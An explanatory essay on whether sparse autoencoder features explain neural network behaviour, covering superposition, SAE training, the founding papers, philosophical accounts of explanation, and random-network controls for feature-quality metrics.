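# Do sparse autoencoder features explain what neural networks do?

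## Sparse autoencoder features and the claims made for them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It represents each state of the larger network as a sum of a few learned directions from a set of thousands or millions. People can label many of these directions, with names such as "Arabic script", "legal terms" or "mistakes in computer code". Each learned unit, with its direction and its strength on a given input, is called an SAE feature, or a feature, and the whole set is called a dictionary.

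The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network's internal workings relate to its behaviour. The mathematics is older than its use on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces it to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. People now argue about whether a list of features, each a nameable direction, explains why a network behaves as it does or only describes the network's activity while it does so.

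### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, so one can measure how far it extends along any direction in that space. Early SAE work mainly used activations from the MLP, a block within each layer whose individual outputs are called neurons, and from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

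Interpreting activations one neuron at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

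The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more underlying features than it has dimensions. An underlying feature is a variable that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French", if such variables exist. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define and offered three working definitions. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

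The hypothesis relies on the fact that a space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but a number of *nearly* perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n. A network that gives each feature one of these nearly perpendicular directions can store far more than n features, but they interfere with one another. When one feature is present, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up a faint signal. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because neighbours then seldom appear together and a nonlinear step can cut the faint signals to zero.

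Elhage and colleagues observed this in toy models. They trained a small network to compress five artificial variables of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the variables were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each variable was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. They added that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

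Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. A network could store two features at right angles to each other, so that they don't overlap, but at a slant to its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition without mentioning neurons. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to read each feature back to a stated accuracy.

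Bricken and colleagues identified another reason a neuron can come to respond to unrelated features. In their example, a network has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the network predicts perfectly in that case and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated features. This argument, along with failed attempts to train networks whose neurons each respond to one feature, persuaded them to decompose trained networks instead.

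### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose that every activation really is a sum of a few underlying directions. Then one could hope to recover those directions by looking for a dictionary from which all the activations can be rebuilt, a few entries at a time. An SAE conducts this search with two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

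Here wᵢ is a learned vector, bᵢ a learned number, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction. Features with strength zero drop out of the sum; the remaining ones are active, or "fire". Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, over millions or billions of activations, to make the average of this quantity small:

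loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second term penalises the use of features, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The directions need a fixed length, or some equivalent correction, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every feature's strength and doubling the length of every direction. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and fix the number of active features instead. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features for each activation. A BatchTopK SAE fixes the total for a batch of activations, so some get more than k features and others fewer.

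This loss has no term for what a feature means or for the larger network's output. The hope that training will still produce meaningful features rests on the premise that optimising for accuracy and sparsity together will align the learned directions with the network's true ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) state this premise and then test it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

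A case in two dimensions shows what the sparsity term does. Let the dictionary consist of three unit directions at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ sum to zero, so adding the same amount of each does not move a point. The activation 2·d₂, the point (−1, √3), therefore also equals d₁ + 3·d₂ + d₃, and more generally t·d₁ + (2 + t)·d₂ + t·d₃ for any t. All of these sums reconstruct the activation perfectly, so they have the same squared error, but they differ in the penalty, which is based on the total strength, 2 + 3t. Since no strength may be negative, the smallest total is 2, at t = 0; at t = 1 it is 5. Counting active features also favors t = 0, which uses one feature, over t = 1, which uses three.

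The encoder can reach this answer in a single step if each wᵢ equals dᵢ and each bᵢ is zero. Two unit directions at 120 degrees have a dot product of −½, so the activation 2·d₂ gives 2 for the second feature and −1 for each of the other two, which the ReLU turns into zeros. The same encoder does worse when two features are present at once. The activation d₁ + d₂ gives ½, ½ and −1, so both features come out at half their strength and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. This interference is why the method needs the *underlying* features to be sparse. Shi and colleagues give an even tighter case, in which two features are stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

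The example assumes that the network produced the activation as 2·d₂. If the network had instead combined its three variables in the amounts 1, 3 and 1, the activation would have been the same, and the SAE would still have reported 2·d₂, because the vector contains no information about which combination produced it. The example also supplies the three directions in advance, whereas a real SAE has to learn them.

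### Labels, ablation and steering

Training produces features that are numbered but unnamed. A feature's label is a short description of what the passages that strongly activate it have in common. Because there are thousands of features, a language model writes the labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, showed GPT-4 five strongly activating fragments per feature, with the activation strength marked on every token, and got back labels such as "legal terms and court case references". They scored each label by how well another model could use it to predict the feature's activation strengths.

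These labels are based on the inputs that activate a feature. To find out how a feature affects the output, researchers intervene on it. In ablation, they set the feature to zero or to its average value, let the rest of the network run as usual, and see which predictions change. In steering, they add the feature's direction to the activation or hold the feature at a chosen strength, often far above what the text would have produced, and see what text the network generates.

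### The founding papers

Cunningham and colleagues studied two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their dictionaries ranged from half to eight times the width of the activation, and each took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor. They compared samples of 150 features with equally many random directions, neuron-like axes, and directions from principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The SAE features got the best label scores, by a wide margin in early layers. Independent component analysis had caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE features scored hardly any better than the alternatives.

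The experimenters also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. Given a sentence like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". They ran a variant with a different name, recorded the feature strengths, and copied some of them into the original run. They had to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to move the prediction the same distance towards the variant's. Ablating a feature that fires on apostrophes mainly lowered the model's prediction of the "s" that often follows one.

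"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" claims that the features are both interpretable and causally important. It also acknowledges that replacing the layer-2 activations of Pythia-70M with reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. The researchers still hoped the technique would be a step towards an "ambitious dream", a complete list of a model's features that is good enough to guarantee the model will not deceive anyone.

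In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a study of about the simplest language model that nobody could yet interpret, a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activations. The resulting dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, though most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. Replacing the MLP's activations with that dictionary's reconstructions preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit to the model's predictions, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

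Their central claim was that features are much closer to having one meaning each than neurons are. They wrote that the question they were least able to answer was how much of the layer the features explain. They were agnostic about whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought the first view gained some support from the fact that similar features appeared in a second model trained from a different random start.

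It was an open question whether the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network, with dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some features were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. These made up about 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

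The live features were more abstract than any in the earlier papers. Some fired on the same subject in several languages, and on pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. One fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Holding this feature at a high value made the model report an error in code that had none. Forcing it far below zero made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. Steering with a different feature led the model to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

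Templeton and colleagues called such results "compelling evidence" that their interpretations match the way the model uses the features. They were more cautious about the features they found for deception and power-seeking, since a model that represents lying does not necessarily lie.

### Five claims about a feature

Calling a feature an "Arabic-script feature" can mean several things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the next. Shi and colleagues sort the literature on a six-level scale, from the presence of a feature in the representation to an explanation of the network's computation. Five claims, ordered from weakest to strongest, are enough to separate most of the disputes about SAEs. The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied in their one-layer model can be the test case for the first four.

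1. The feature helps to reconstruct activations. Without it the squared error goes up. Training rewards exactly this, so it is the least one should expect of a working feature, and it has no particular connection with Arabic.

2. The feature's label predicts when it fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% where the feature is strongly active. Prediction in the other direction is looser: the feature misses some instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", on which a different feature fires. This claim relates a feature to a body of text, and it could hold even if the network made no use of the feature whatever.

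3. The network represents the labelled concept. On this claim the network has a variable of its own for Arabic script, and the feature matches it. Activations carry traces of the text that went in, whether or not later computation draws on them, and an SAE may pick those traces up. Bricken and colleagues concede the point: a feature could in theory reflect structure in the data and have no relevance to the network's function. The network's variable might also be something broader or narrower that happens to coincide with Arabic script in the passages people looked at.

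4. The feature affects behaviour. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and holding it at its maximum after the numbers 1 to 10 changed the continuation in the way the label would suggest. The SAE never saw the model's outputs in training, so this agreement is a real check on it. An effect does not guarantee the third claim, however, because a direction can change the output under a label that is wrong or only partly right.

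5. The feature is part of the mechanism of a behaviour. A mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation, which together produce some phenomenon. To place a feature in one, a researcher has to show what makes the feature fire, what it drives in turn, and that the network actually gets from input to output by that route. Cunningham and colleagues made a start with a feature that predicts closing parentheses. They ablated the features of the previous layer one at a time, kept those whose removal weakened it most, and repeated the procedure further back, which gave them a small causal tree. At the scale of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they still lacked rigorous methods for judging whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

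## The difference between describing a network and explaining it

Templeton and colleagues showed that their code-error feature affects what Claude 3 Sonnet writes. When the model then reports an error in a faulty program, we might say that it answered X because feature F was active. Philosophers of science have proposed at least four standards for an explanation, and this statement falls short of each in a different way. An explanation might have to derive an event from laws, identify what would have made a difference to it, describe the mechanism behind it, or show that it fits a pattern covering many other facts.

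### Derivation from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, distinguished "why?" questions from "what?" questions and proposed a form for answers to "why?" The explanandum is the sentence describing the phenomenon. The explanans is the set of sentences that account for it, some stating particular conditions and others general laws. In their first example, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury drops for a moment before it rises. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube containing mercury and that the water is hot. The laws are that both materials expand when heated, mercury more than glass, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the tube widens first, so the mercury sinks, and that the mercury rises once the heat reaches it.

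Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement of what is being explained (the explanandum) must follow logically from the statements that explain it (the explanans). The explanans must also contain laws that the derivation needs, be testable, and be true. Anyone who had such an explanation before the event could have used it to predict the event. By this standard, saying that a car overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed does not explain the accident. The statement contains no law and omits most of the circumstances involved, so nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

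"Because feature F was active" is an incomplete explanation of a model's answer. Completing it would require a law such as "whenever F exceeds strength s in a prompt of kind K, the model's most probable answer is X", and evidence that this prompt is of kind K. Neither SAE training nor a feature's label supplies such a law. Ablation and steering on many prompts might supply a rough one, but it would be an unusual law because it would apply to only one trained network and further training could make it false. It is also hard to say what makes a general statement a law. Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, counted this among the most vexing problems for the view that explanations require laws.

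A neural network's weights and input together entail its output, so deriving the output is not enough to explain it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the complete record of the arithmetic from input x to output y the "straightforward explanation", and point out that it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. The record is true and checkable, and the arithmetic holds for every input, much as a law would. But it wouldn't show a reader why the model classified the program as faulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such a record is rarely a *good* explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, criticize a similar mistake they call the re-description fallacy, in which people try to settle what a language model can do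 by saying that it only predicts the next token or multiplies matrices.

### What would have made a difference

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) is the standard statement of interventionism, which ties explanation to what would change if someone altered part of a system. On Millière and Buckner's definition, X directly causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables stay fixed. X can cause Y without Y causing X. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

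On this reading, the sentence about F means that if F had been off and everything else the same, the model would have answered differently, or at least given X a lower probability. Researchers can test this with a precision no neuroscientist has, but they have to decide what "everything else the same" means, because SAE directions overlap. In the example of three directions at 120 degrees, the activation d₁ + d₂ gives the first two features a strength of ½ each. Subtracting ½·d₂ raises the first feature's strength to ¾, even though nobody changed that feature directly. Holding the first feature at ½ would be a different experiment, and the network might respond differently.

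Suppose ablating F changes the answer whichever ablation method is used. The sentence is then true as a causal claim, and on Woodward's account it explains something, because it identifies a condition on which the answer depended. But it does not describe how F produced the answer.

### Epicycles

Greek astronomers, most notably Ptolemy, represented a planet's wandering as motion around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger one. With enough circles, each turning at a whole-number multiple of some basic rate, this method can match any continuous repeating path as closely as one likes, even a scribble that ends where it began. So if the number of circles is unlimited, a good fit gives no information about what produced the path.

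A small number of circles can mislead too. Set a pendulum swinging gently so that the bob traces an ellipse reaching 5 cm from the centre one way and 3 cm the other. Two circles reproduce the path exactly:

(5·cos θ, 3·sin θ) = (4·cos θ, 4·sin θ) + (cos θ, −sin θ)

The first circle has a radius of 4 cm, and the second has a radius of 1 cm and turns in the opposite direction at the same rate. Friction aside, this description predicts where the bob will be at any later time. Yet the pendulum has no parts that correspond to the circles. Gravity and the string together pull the bob back towards the middle with a force nearly proportional to its distance from there. The difference matters when conditions change. Shortening the string to a quarter of its length makes the bob swing twice as fast. We can work this out from gravity and the string, but someone who had only the circles would have to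 measure the new motion and fit the circles again.

We can even ablate an epicycle. If we give the pendulum bob the position and velocity for the larger circle alone, it travels around that circle. But the bob's elliptical path is also the sum of a 5 cm swing from side to side and a 3 cm swing back and forth, and we can ablate either swing just as successfully. Both decompositions fit the path and pass the intervention test, but neither includes gravity or the string.

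The comparison with SAEs is only partly fair. Unlimited circles are guaranteed to fit, whereas an SAE can fail because it has to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a fixed dictionary. Even when an SAE succeeds, one still has to test how well the same procedure does on data that lack the structure in question. The comparison does hold in that an accurate sum of directions, like an accurate sum of circles, can match its target without showing what produced it.

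### Mechanisms

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw on a distinction that the philosopher Carl Craver helped develop. A descriptive, or "phenomenal", model captures how a system behaves without aiming to capture its causal structure, while a mechanistic model shows how the behaviour arises. The two circles are an exact descriptive model of the pendulum.

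The mechanistic view of explanation grew out of work on biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, its earliest clear statement was Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993). *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the definition that others usually start from, which is that mechanisms are "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For instance, when one nerve cell signals to another, the first releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and so change the voltage of the second cell. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Organisation also matters, because the cells must be close enough together for diffusion to work.

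This account adds activities to a list of parts. Machamer and colleagues remark that what penicillin does, rather than penicillin itself, causes pneumonia to disappear. If one writes a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is.

The sentence about F contains one entity and one finishing condition, joined only by the word "because". It leaves out how the prompt activated F and how F led to the answer. It also leaves out the organisation, since other features may have promoted or suppressed X at the same time.

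Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe how Olah and colleagues closed such gaps for neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. The researchers sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families by what each responded to, then traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. They found that filters for simple stripes feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. This algorithm uses about 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences.

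The researchers also considered a rival hypothesis, that the neurons were detecting a few particular curved objects. They showed the network artificial curves and found that the neurons responded regardless of colour or fill. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the proposed algorithm, and its responses to the same images closely resembled those of the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test because the researchers' own hypothesis would very probably have failed it if it were false. The evidence is strong, but what the circuit explains is limited. It shows why certain neurons in the early layers respond to curves, not how the classifier decides that a picture shows a cat. The circuit also consists of neurons rather than SAE features.

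### Unification

People also ask why a general regularity holds. Hempel and Oppenheim answered that we explain a regularity by showing that it follows from a more general one. Light obeys the law of refraction because it is a certain type of wave, and all waves of that type obey the law. Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. Philip Kitcher developed this idea into a separate account of explanation in "Explanatory Unification" (1981). He argued that science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive as many phenomena as it can.

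By this standard, a single answer and a single feature are not enough to judge an explanation by. The code-error feature is interesting because it fires on several kinds of programming mistake. If one account of how the model uses this feature covered the model's answers in all those cases, it would replace several separate explanations. The sentence about F describes only part of such a pattern.

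Breadth alone doesn't make a description a good explanation, though. "It is a sum of circles" fits every repeating path because it rules none of them out. Kitcher required explanatory patterns to be stringent, so that not just anything fits them. A label as loose as "technical content" would be similarly uninformative because it would fit a great many answers. Breadth and simplicity are virtues of an explanation, and how much they should count in its favour is a separate question from whether it is causal.

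### Three things to explain

The discussion so far has been about explaining a single output. But researchers train SAEs on activations, and many of the hopes for the method are about explaining general patterns in the network's behaviour. Success with one of these three does not carry over to the others.

An SAE describes an activation compactly, as a sum of directions with certain strengths, but it doesn't explain why the activation is that vector. The encoder calculates the strengths from the activation itself, so nobody could have used them to predict it, and they fail Hempel and Oppenheim's test. They also cannot have caused the activation, because its causes lie in the input and the earlier layers.

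An activation comes before the network's answer, so it can be one of the answer's causes. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to weigh a feature by its contribution to squared error, which may have little to do with the feature's effect on the answer. For example, an activation might have a component of length 10 that later layers ignore and a perpendicular component of length 0.1 that decides between "yes" and "no". An SAE that drops the small component loses only about 0.01% of the activation's squared length, but that includes all the information that determines the answer.

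A general pattern is harder still to explain, as Kästner and Crook's example of CLIP shows. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with their captions. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the part of the picture that drove this output partly explains it, but doesn't explain why CLIP goes by labels at all. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to written words for it. This explained the mistake and let them predict others like it, although ordinary reliability tests had given no warning of such mistakes.

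Kästner and Crook use examples like this to argue for mechanistic interpretability. Methods that explain one decision at a time can help a person contest that decision, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all, and an airport scanner with CLIP's weakness would be dangerous. They argue that anticipating behaviour in new situations requires knowing the network's functional organisation, meaning its relevant components and how they work together. They distinguish such "holistic" explanations from "global" methods, such as a plot of how each input affects the output on average, which cover a whole model without revealing its structure.

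They also answer several objections. Nobody could examine GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one, but this is unnecessary because the same motifs recur and a description can stop well above the level of parameters. If people lack the concepts for what a network does, they can invent them, as biologists have often done. A network may not divide neatly into parts, but decomposability is a matter of degree, and researchers can only find out how far a particular network decomposes by trying.

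These replies are good reasons to look for mechanisms, but they are not evidence that SAE features are the parts of one. Williams and colleagues add that an internal component helps explain a system only once someone has shown what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole, so the search for mechanisms includes careful behavioural experiments, especially on edge cases and breakdowns. They also mention critics in the philosophy of neuroscience who favour explanations that cite causes without mechanisms. On that view, a well-tested sentence about F might be enough of an explanation, at least for someone who only wants to change the answer.

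### Explanations inside the network

An explanation can show how a network really works only if the network contains something for it to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to show that networks do contain such a thing.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's first premise is that a network that generalises, meaning it does well on inputs it never saw in training, contains internal structure, which they define as compressibility. An equation and a starting state are enough to regenerate every position of an ideal pendulum, whereas a stream of random numbers has no shorter description. The world contains compressible regularities, the training data reflect them, and a network that succeeds on new data has learned some of them. The premise is plausible but does not cover everything a network does, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that models sometimes rely on memorised answers or on bundles of faulty heuristics.

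The second premise is that this structure amounts to an implicit explanation of the network's outputs. This explanation, called the ur-explanation, is the idealised account of the model's behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the structures it has learned, and it consists of computations over representations. The argument still works if the premise means only that the network contains the facts a correct explanation would have to state. This weaker reading avoids the objection that an explanation is usually something one person gives and another understands, and that a pendulum, for example, is not an explanation of its own swing.

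From these premises they conclude that explanatory faithfulness is well defined. An explanation is faithful to a model, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it yields at each layer closely match the model's own. This is more demanding than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs agree. Suppose a machine adds the whole numbers from 1 to 4 by keeping a running total, so that its successive states are 1, 3, 6 and 10. An explanation in which the machine multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result would be behaviourally faithful, because it also gives 10, but it would describe the wrong procedure.

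An SAE reconstruction resembles the model's activation, but this definition requires E to *generate* the activations from the input, and an SAE only re-encodes an activation that the network has already produced. The complete record of the arithmetic is perfectly faithful, because it yields exactly the model's activations at every layer, so faithfulness alone is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be compact and stated in terms of learned concepts, but the definition can't settle how much detail one may give up for compactness.

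They go on to define a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability as one that meets four conditions.

An explanation of a network must be *model-level*, which means it covers the model and not the system around it. A language model turns tokens into probabilities for the next token. The surrounding system picks a token, feeds it back, and may add instructions or tools. An explanation of the model can show why X was probable at some step, but "the model answered X" also depends on how the system picked the token.

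An explanation must be *ontic*, meaning that the entities it mentions are real. Suppose someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This account is causal, but it fails as an explanation because the aether doesn't exist. Whether SAE features are real in this sense is disputed.

An explanation of a network must be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it traces a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps. Similarly, a dictionary of features for one layer offers candidates for the parts of an explanation, but researchers still have to supply the steps that connect them.

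An explanation must also be *falsifiable*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss this condition only briefly, but it matters for labels. Someone who claims that F made the model report an error should be able to name in advance a result that would refute the claim, such as the model still reporting the error after F is removed. If researchers broaden the label whenever a case doesn't fit, no result could count against it.

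The conditions define one kind of explanation without ranking it above others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that work that doesn't meet them, such as finding human concepts in a network without tracing causes, may be useful in itself or as an input to mechanistic work. A labelled dictionary fits this description before anyone has experimented on the model.

### What an SAE takes for granted

An SAE's results depend on its users' assumptions as well as on the data, even though nobody specifies which features it should find. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when it depends on assumptions that the observer brings to it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use SAEs as their example. Anyone who uses an SAE assumes that the network represents features as directions and that few of them are active at a time. Choosing a particular design adds further assumptions. The TopK rule, for instance, makes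 sense if features are seldom both weak and important, but the component of length 0.1 in the example above is an exception.

Better engineering could not remove the need for such assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a result by Locatello and colleagues that, in general, no unsupervised method can separate the underlying factors in data without prior assumptions about their structure. They mention two ways to justify an assumption, that it is probably true of the data or that it leads to results people find easier to understand. One justification can hold without the other. A sparse dictionary is evidence of how the network is organised if sparsity is a fact about the network, but if people impose sparsity because short lists are easier to read, the sparsity of the result reflects what readers find easy.

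How detailed an explanation must be depends on its purpose. A coarse account may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model away from a topic, but not nearly enough for someone who has to guarantee that the model is safe. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one always interprets a neural network at a given scale of precision, and they add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Two possible measures are mean squared error on activations and the change in the model's predictions, and they can rank the same pair of dictionaries differently.

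### Whether the internal explanation is unique

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation exists and is unique. To argue this, they adapt the no-miracles argument, which philosophers use to defend the truth of scientific theories. According to this argument, if our best theories were far from the truth, their success at predicting new phenomena would be a miracle.

They apply the argument twice. First, neural networks make accurate predictions about new data, which would be miraculous if their internal representations and computations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things and regularities in the world. So the network contains an explanation to be found. Second, suppose a researcher's account E correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer, and interventions confirm the role of the representations it mentions. This success would also be a remarkable coincidence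 if E were badly wrong, so E is probably close to the ur-explanation. Their example of an account that does this well is Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a small network that performs modular arithmetic. They acknowledge that other explanations in the field do worse layer by layer, and that the statistical tests researchers actually run may be much too weak to support the inference.

An account's success is evidence that it matches *something* real, though Ptolemy's astronomers also predicted the positions of planets well, with circles that correspond to nothing in the sky. Success doesn't show that the account is the only correct one, because two different accounts can succeed equally well, and the argument that success would otherwise be a miracle then supports both. The pendulum's ellipse, for example, could be described with circles or with straight swings. In an activation, 2·d₂ and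 d₁ + 3·d₂ + d₃ were the same vector, so a definition of faithfulness that compares only vectors cannot distinguish them, although they involve different variables.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's position also contains a tension. They define the ur-explanation as an *idealised* explanation, but later argue that the ideal explanation is relative to the interpreter's concepts and aims, so different interpreters could have different ideals. They could reply that the network's computation is fixed and that people describe it differently for different purposes. But the only thing their argument clearly shows to be fixed is the complete record of the arithmetic, which they themselves consider a poor explanation. They would need a separate argument to show that there is only one correct explanation at the level of features.

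Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that researchers should look for a single true decomposition of a network. A biologist can treat the firing of a nerve cell as one activity within a larger mechanism, or break it down into the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

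Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept most of this, because ion channels are parts of firing cells, so a single complete account could cover both levels. Rival decompositions at the same level, like the circles and the swings, are harder because neither fits inside the other. Choosing between them requires either an experiment for which they predict different results or an assumption that favours one.

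## Whether good scores show that real structure was found

Researchers often defend SAE features with a narrower version of the no-miracles argument. They argue that if a dictionary reconstructs activations accurately from a few features at a time, and people can name most of those features, it has probably found the variables the network itself uses.

The strength of this argument depends on how unlikely a dictionary would be to pass both tests without having found those variables. Suppose a dictionary that has found the network's variables gets a good score 95% of the time, and one that hasn't gets a good score 5% of the time. A good score then multiplies the odds that the dictionary has found the variables by 19. If the second figure is 90% instead, a good score multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Examining a successful dictionary more closely won't provide the second figure, so researchers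 need to run the same analysis on a null model, a system known to lack the structure they are looking for.

A famous null model comes from neuroscience. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose readings predicted what the photographs showed, because it compared many spots without correcting for their number. With 10,000 independent comparisons and a 5% threshold, chance alone produces about 500 false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system with no relevant mechanism.

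### Networks with random weights

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so it can serve as a control for SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model. In two versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance; only one of these kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for each token). The third version was Pythia before its first training step. The fourth, a noise control, kept the trained weights but gave every token a fresh random embedding each time it appeared.

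A language model wrote labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE. The same model then used each label to judge whether the marked tokens in a passage were ones the feature fires on. The score was the probability that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures followed much the same pattern. The random networks scored lower than the trained one in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The result for the smallest model fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

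Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. Text may already have the kind of structure an SAE looks for, and a random network may simply pass it on. Let an input be a sparse sum x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Wx is again a sparse sum with the same strengths, but along new directions. An SAE trained on Wx could therefore recover z, and people could label its features, even though W was never trained. z is sparse for text because any particular word is absent from most positions. The noise control fits this explanation, since it destroys the link between a word and its vector.

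The other possibility is that random networks create sparsity themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could describe the output with almost as few active features as when the input was sparse. They leave open which explanation matters more for language models.

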